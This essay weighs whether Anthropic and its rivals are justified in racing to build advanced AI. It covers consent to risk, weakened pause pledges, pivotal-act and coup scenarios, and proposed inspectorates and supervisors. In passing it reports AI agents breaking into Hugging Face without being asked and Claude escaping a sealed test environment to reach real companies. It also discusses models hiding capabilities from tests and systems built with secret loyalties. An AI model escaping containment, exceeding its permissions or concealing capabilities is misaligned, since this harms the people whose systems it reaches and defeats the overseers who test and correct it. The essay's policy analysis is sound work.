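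The formula also applies to the decision to join, which Anthropic made in 2021. If Anthropic closed now, its rivals would keep what they had learned from it, and much of the risk it added would remain. So joining could have been a mistake even if staying is now right. The reverse is also possible. At Los Alamos, many scientists had a good reason to join but never asked whether they still had a good reason to stay.

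### A rule that would permit every company

A company cannot reasonably claim a permission that it would deny to others in the same position. Suppose the rule is that a company may build dangerous AI if it sincerely believes it is more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. OpenAI's founders believed this about Google, and Anthropic's believed it about OpenAI. The rule would permit both companies to build it, along with any others that sincerely believe the same about their rivals. In a newspaper column, Sharma and Monalisa write that each company can see itself as responsible "while the race as a whole remains irresponsible".

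Requiring the belief to be true would rule out companies that overrate themselves, but a company that overrates itself can't tell that it does.

A defender of Anthropic could instead propose a rule about conduct, such as allowing a company to build powerful AI only if it publishes its risk assessments, lets outsiders inspect its work and supports laws that would bind it too. Any company could meet these conditions, so they don't give Anthropic a special exemption.

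This is a better answer, but someone other than the company has to decide whether it has met the conditions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring qualified outsiders to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder, a government agency could then block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei also compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and if governments are that slow, companies will be judging themselves for some time.

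A rule about a company's conduct would also need to limit the risk itself. Otherwise a company could comply by publishing its risk assessment, admitting inspectors and supporting regulation, while still running a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström complains that the heads of AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they are risking.

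He wants collective consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI is a central issue, and he points out that no such election has taken place. He does not think each person should have a veto, as a patient has over an operation. That would stop every large project that put anyone at risk.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2 per cent chance of human extinction from AI, because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to one release at a time. If each new model carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

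Anthropic could reply that delay also harms people who have not agreed to it. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from about 50 to 95 per cent within a few years, and Amodei thinks AI could bring many more such cures. Someone who is ill now might reasonably object to waiting. But this is a disagreement about which risks are worth taking, and neither Amodei nor Häggström has special authority to settle it for everyone else.

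The company could also reply that it is not the source of the risk. If it closed, people would still face the danger from its rivals, which they have not agreed to either. If the choice were between a 20 per cent risk without Anthropic and a 19 per cent risk with it, most people would presumably choose the lower risk. But they might prefer a third option, in which every company stops. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He may know better than most people whether a halt is feasible, but everyone should have a say in whether it is desirable.

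### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went to work at Anthropic although he accepts much of the case against it. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He wrote at the time that this technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He also wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

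Carlsmith thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't justify building it with what we know today. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it if Anthropic doesn't, and he supports removing that justification by stopping everyone. He says a wiser world would not let Anthropic or any of its competitors go ahead.

He does not think this means Anthropic should close while the others continue. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

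Carlsmith also treats his own choice as separate from the company's. Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, he might still do good by working there, just as a careful safety officer might at a badly run chemical plant. This argument is stronger than the one offered to George the chemist, because George was supposed to take a job in order to do it slowly, while Carlsmith hopes to make the product safer.

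But an employee who makes a product safer may also make it easier to sell, and a respected philosopher adds to the company's reputation. Carlsmith discusses the risks that his colleagues might change his views, that his salary and shares might make him less willing to harm the business, and that people might read his move as an endorsement. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and agreed with Anthropic that he could publish freely on anything except his work there. If he could no longer write as he wished, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

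He was less definite about the company. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so. A reader asked what conditions would make that right. That question is worth settling early, because the people who have to answer it later will have more to lose.

### Commitments that became expensive

In 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a responsible scaling policy, in which it promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

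The change fits the company's general argument, because if Anthropic stopped alone while level with a less careful rival, the rival would take the lead. But the promise now applies only when Anthropic is well ahead and has the least to lose by pausing. It no longer covers a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to neglect safety. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a safer rival was meant for close races, and it also weakened over time.

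In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). But in August Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks without waiting for anyone else, which is some evidence against his view.

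The company kept another commitment despite more serious consequences. It supplied Claude to the American military on the condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the dispute went to court.

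A critical article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes these limits as part of Anthropic's brand. They may well be, but a company that cared only about its brand might have found a quieter way to keep the contract. The refusal is good evidence for premise 4, that the group's judgement and motives will hold up under pressure.

Some people objected that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how to defend the country. They were right about who should have that authority, but Anthropic was refusing to sell, as any supplier may, not giving the army orders. The department could buy from someone else. The objection would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only company able to do the work.

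Anthropic came closer to exclusive control with Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so in April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. This was probably safer than a general release, but it also meant a private company chose whose systems would be protected first. Amodei later cited the model as evidence that the kind of transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough.

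### The breaches of 2026 and a resignation

During a security test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, got out of a test environment that should have been sealed and reached the systems of three real companies, as Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* recounts. The British government's AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised online actions by models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Militants in Yemen also got some help from Claude with rocket-guidance software, although it blocked many of their requests and they failed to develop the weapons.

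The attack on Hugging Face was worse than any known incident at Anthropic. But Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to them, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry. That would include Google and Meta, although he gave no details of their incidents in that passage. If he is right that the whole industry shares the problem, the difference between *r* and *q* may be small, and so may the benefit of having Anthropic in the lead.

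Ranking the companies by their number of incidents would be unfair, because a company that looks hard for breaches and reports every one would seem worse than one that does neither. A fair comparison needs someone with inside access to several companies.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", according to Sharma and Monalisa. They add that some researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested, so he probably gave up a good deal of money.

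This is one person's judgement, and few people outside the companies can check it. It does not contradict the claim that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, since both could be reckless and OpenAI more so. But it is evidence that *q* is too high, whatever *r* is.

### Inspectors who can look but not stop

In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and the speed at which AI was now helping to build more capable AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

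1. Each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is plausible, but also convenient for Anthropic, because a pause in 2023 would have left it behind OpenAI. By 2026 the two companies were in the lead, and a coordinated slowdown would help keep them there. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Jaswant Singh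 had made much the same complaint about the nuclear treaty.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest example so far of the race to the top, because a competitor publicly matched a specific safety measure.

The evaluators' job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while the evaluators are there at the company's invitation. An outside check must be able to inspect a decision and stop it, and Amodei does not include stopping decisions among the evaluators' tasks.

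Their access should still improve on ordinary testing. Häggström argues that tests are worthless if a model can tell it is being tested and hide what it can do. Someone who watches the training has more chances to notice such hiding than someone who receives only the finished model. But if the company's own researchers can't tell what a model is aiming at, a visitor with the same access may not be able to either.

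In November Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give evaluators access. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. If the law gave an independent body the power to enforce these limits, it would provide the check that Anthropic's voluntary commitments lack.

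Meanwhile, the company was preparing to go public. It had confidentially submitted a draft filing to American regulators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Some readers therefore saw the September essay as advertising. In January, Fortune (2026) had already called *The Adolescence of Technology* as much a marketing message as a warning, because many of the measures that make Claude safer also make it more reliable, and businesses pay for reliability.

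Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports this claim, but the weakened promise to pause does not. When a decision serves both safety and profit, we can infer little from it about which the company would choose if the two conflicted.

The company's legal structure should make it easier to choose safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint some of its directors. A reader of Carlsmith's post understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024, so investors alone could not dismiss Amodei. But the reader noted that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's rules and then replace the board. If so, the trust can protect the mission only while most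 owners want it to, and a public listing would bring in many owners who bought shares to make money.

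## One dominant developer, a merged laboratory or an inspectorate

In October 2026 Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the race to superintelligence could end in three ways. Governments could set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The leading laboratories could merge, or pool their work in one organisation that supplied models to the countries taking part. Or one developer could get so far ahead that it could "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI.

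This account comes from the technology news site The Information, which relied on two unnamed people, according to 龙玥's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Other outlets repeated the story, so their agreement does not confirm it. Altman apparently favoured the inspectorate and said OpenAI would decide within a year which path to promote. He said of the dominant developer, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. That part is easy to believe because he had said something similar on a podcast in July. Infobae reports that he warned against any company, person or model having more power than the rest of the world combined, even if this made people safer for a while.

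### Disabling every rival

Altman reportedly called the option of a dominant developer "the Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that a careful first developer of AGI would not be enough, because chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so within a few years several others could build an AI that destroys the world. He concluded that someone would have to use the first controllable AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled one. His usual example was "burn all GPUs".

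He added that he did not advocate this particular act and used it only to show roughly how much power the task would need. He also thought nobody was on course to build an AI they could trust with it.

A pivotal act would be the strongest form of exclusive control. A developer that destroys its rivals' chips prevents them from working out their own methods, which they could still do if it only kept its methods secret. It would need a right to destroy other people's property in countries where it has no public authority. Few would object to the destruction if those people really were about to kill everyone. But the developer would itself be deciding that they were, and acting on that decision would make it the most powerful organisation in the world.

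The label fits Yudkowsky's old essay better than his present views. In the reported version, a developer grows rich from an AI that improves itself, then deprives its rivals of computing power. Yudkowsky's aim was to prevent extinction, and since 2023 he has called for governments to halt large training runs worldwide, with no exceptions. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan that needs Altman's agreement is probably the wrong plan. A worldwide halt would also bind the leading developer and would need inspectors, so it is closer to the inspectorate Altman prefers than to the plan he named after Yudkowsky.

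According to one of The Information's sources, some staff took the name as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has ties to people there. But Amodei himself has warned that AI companies might seize power.

### What the plan does to the planners

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AI laboratory should shut down all the others by force, for example by hacking them or destroying their hardware.

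Critch predicted that a company with this plan would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility to the rest of the world. Its rivals would hear of the plan from former staff, fear for their own safety and race harder. Colleagues would suspect anyone who disagreed of being ready to betray the plan. If the team got the power it wanted, it would feel pressure to use that power before anyone could stop it. In the model of the race by Armstrong and colleagues, the rivals' fear would count as higher enmity, which makes the leading team take fewer precautions.

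Critch agrees humanity may need a way to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but thinks AI companies should not prepare it. A company could instead show neutral outsiders what its systems can do and help them regulate. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests spreading the change across many people and institutions, which takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

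Several readers replied that Critch had missed why people want a pivotal act, which is that they have given up on persuading institutions. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," one wrote. Another critic challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler, but four years later there is still no worldwide ban.

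These replies show that cooperation is hard, but they do not answer Critch's point that planning to act alone makes it harder. A group that wants to act alone also has a motive to believe that cooperation is hopeless. One commenter suggested that a shock can change what governments care about without making them wiser. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have been such a shock, because by October three rival companies were designing a standards body together. This gives Critch some support, though the agreements the companies and the government have reached so far are weak.

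### Power that needs no helpers

Dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do this work instead. They describe three dangers:

- the head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him;
- someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that an army or government later relies on;
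- a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, which worked because the company could not run without them. If AI did most of the research, the company's leaders could ignore such a threat. This weakens premise 4, about holding up under pressure, because employees' ability to quit is part of what keeps leaders to their promises.

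The argument is a forecast, and nobody has staged a coup of this kind. In 2026, AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments often enough that a would-be dictator could hardly rely on them. But the danger exists whatever the leader currently intends, and it applies to a merged laboratory or a government project as much as to a company. The three writers therefore want developers to share powerful capabilities among several parties and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

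### Who would own a merged laboratory

Altman called the merger "the Demis plan". About ten years earlier, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had suggested an AI institution like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together. If the leading laboratories merged, none would have to cut precautions to keep up with another. But no rival would be strong enough to restrain the merged laboratory, and HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* points out that stopping it from becoming too powerful would be a new problem.

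Much would depend on who owned it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compared private projects, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The table gives his rankings, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private | National | US-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
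| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from catastrophic accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Does not provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks a national project last on misuse because it would concentrate power that could undermine democracy at home, and last on conflict because other countries might fear it. His rankings suggest that handing AI from companies to a government would not be better in every respect, but they are one researcher's judgements, and he does not claim to settle the debate.

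Belfield prefers the alliance partly because more governments would have to agree to its decisions. The allies would also have some power. A Dutch company, ASML, and a Taiwanese one, TSMC, are essential to making advanced chips, so their governments could threaten to cut off supplies. Belfield admits that the threat would not be very credible, since America's East Asian allies depend on it for their defence. He also thinks that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has far more military uses than CERN's physics and the risk of espionage is too high.

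### What a government could add

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make an American government project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although people dispute whether this would work in practice. The effect inside the United States would be much like that of the plan Altman called terrible. But a president would be using a law that an elected Congress had passed and could repeal, whereas a company that disabled its rivals would have no such authority.

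Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board that could approve or forbid the training of each new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a worker who disagreed with a decision could have someone else argue the case anonymously. These checks would be stronger than any that AI companies have accepted.

But she would fill the board with technical experts. Robert Dahl thought such experts were no better qualified than anyone else to decide what risk is worth taking for, say, a year's lead over a rival. Congress could partly address this objection by adding members who are not experts, as Cambridge did when it chose a nurse and a nun to review DNA research.

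It could not give the board authority over people abroad. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Adding the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia would raise the share to about 13 per cent. An alliance would have more authority than one country, and one country more than a company, but most of the people at risk would still have no vote.

### Whether democracies must get there first

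Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. The argument assumes that AGI would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. An authoritarian government could use that advantage to end free elections permanently. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI first.

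This argument applies premise 3, the claim to better judgement, to countries. It is more convincing for countries than for companies, because voters and courts can restrain an elected government. If the choice really were between an American and a Chinese world government, this restraint would be a strong reason to prefer the American one. But a democracy is safer only while people can still restrain it, and Davidson and his colleagues argue that powerful AI could take away that ability.

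Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would bring domination. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep because AI companies' security is not good enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. If one country seemed about to dominate the rest, the others would have a reason to sabotage or bomb its data centres, which could lead to nuclear war. A company planning to disable its rivals would give them the same reason to strike first.

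They therefore change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. A side that races alone now gets 3 instead of 4, because domination is less likely. If both sides race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because a catastrophe is more likely. If both hold back, each still gets 3, and a side that holds back alone still gets 0.

On these figures, a country never does worse by racing, whatever its rival does. The case against racing therefore depends on whether restraint changes the rival's behaviour. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does, so racing brings 1. If the country holds back, the rival also holds back with probability *p*, so restraint brings 3*p* on average. Restraint is better if *p* is above one in three, or above two in three with the original payoffs. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree that racing is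 dangerous can still disagree about whether to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint can work if countries can verify each other's promises and punish those who break them, which is a reason to consider an inspectorate.

### An inspectorate that can only inspect

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an inspectorate for superintelligence in May 2023. It would inspect AI systems, require audits and track the use of computing power and energy. Every country building frontier models would have to take part, including China. Inc. Russia reported that in October 2026 Altman complained to staff that there were few workable proposals for limiting the speed of development, and said that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. He could sincerely want an inspectorate and still race until there is one, but every other company can justify racing in the same way.

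The IAEA is also weaker than its reputation suggests. It can report a country to the United Nations Security Council for breaking the rules, but it can't make the country stop, and any permanent member can veto action. The agency reported North Korea in 2003, and North Korea tested a bomb three years later.

Belfield suggests adding controls on chips, so that only countries whose regulation the inspectorate had certified could import the most advanced ones. This could work better than the equivalent controls on nuclear equipment, because many steps in AI chip production have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. It would fail against a country that made its own chips, or if better methods allowed developers to train dangerous models without huge data centres. The countries that control the supply would also decide who else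 may have the chips, much as the five recognised nuclear powers do with nuclear technology. As with the Baruch Plan, each side would want the other to take the first risk.

### Who can stop a developer now

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Infobae reports that the accord's drafters called it morally binding and that it contains no means of enforcement.

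OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would support the independent evaluators working inside AI companies and set rules for reporting accidents. In October the three companies still disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Hassabis had proposed a similar body in July that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee, and whose voluntary reviews might later become binding (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)).

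The companies' model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's power to expel brokers matters because the law generally requires those who deal with the public to be members. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a company could leave the Standards Authority and keep operating as before.

Meta and Nvidia say that the Authority would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Both have an interest in saying so, since Meta competes with the three and Nvidia sells chips to newcomers. They may still be right, because safety rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If inspections cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.04 per cent of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would pay 20 per cent. The solution is to base the rules on how dangerous a model is and to keep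 the three companies from writing them, rather than to have no inspections.

Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill. 龙 reports that it would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also require AI companies to undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year.

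The table compares these checks with a proposal by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

| Check | What it would do | Power to stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and outside audits | None |
| Evaluators inside companies | Inspect, advise and report | None |
| Standards Authority | Set standards and rules for reporting accidents | None announced by October 2026 |
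| Anthropic's draft bill | Require assessments and allow the government to intervene | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Supervisor proposed in *Who Can Say No?* | Inspect, give warnings and order a halt | Yes, as long as the company honours its contract |

The American government already has some power of this kind. According to Inc. Russia, it restricted exports by Anthropic in June 2026 over possible vulnerabilities in the company's Fable model, and Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model. But export law controls who may receive a product, so it is a poor tool for deciding whether a company should train its next model.

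### The questions in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

They require each answer to give a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. Each must also identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or say that nobody has. For example, a company could state how many decisions it changed after someone objected, which would be more informative than a promise to take safety seriously.

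The first question already arises at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organisations. Afterwards, some employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but outsiders can't judge that, and the researchers' colleagues may now be slower to object.

Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's evaluators with bank supervisors. They point out that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay and can move from questions to warnings to orders. They propose a supervisor with similar powers, paid from a common fund, who could halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents working outside a sealed test environment. They suggest asking who can fire the supervisor to judge whether the supervisor is independent.

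For the third question, companies would publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. They would also state in advance which checks must be finished before the next step. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised activity, but they did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Repeated delays like that would be a serious problem at a company that builds a new model every few months.

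Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea. They are still frank about its limits. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would also rely on the company for access, and often on people who had worked for an AI company.

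They suggest starting with publication, which one company can do alone, and then moving to contracts. The power to halt training would begin only when enough companies had signed, to protect those that sign early. But a company that stood to lose years of work in a halt could still withdraw or move the work abroad. The supervisor would also have only the companies' consent, not that of the people at risk. For both reasons it would eventually need a law. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was working on how companies should report breaches and rogue models, and had ruled out pushing for new legislation.
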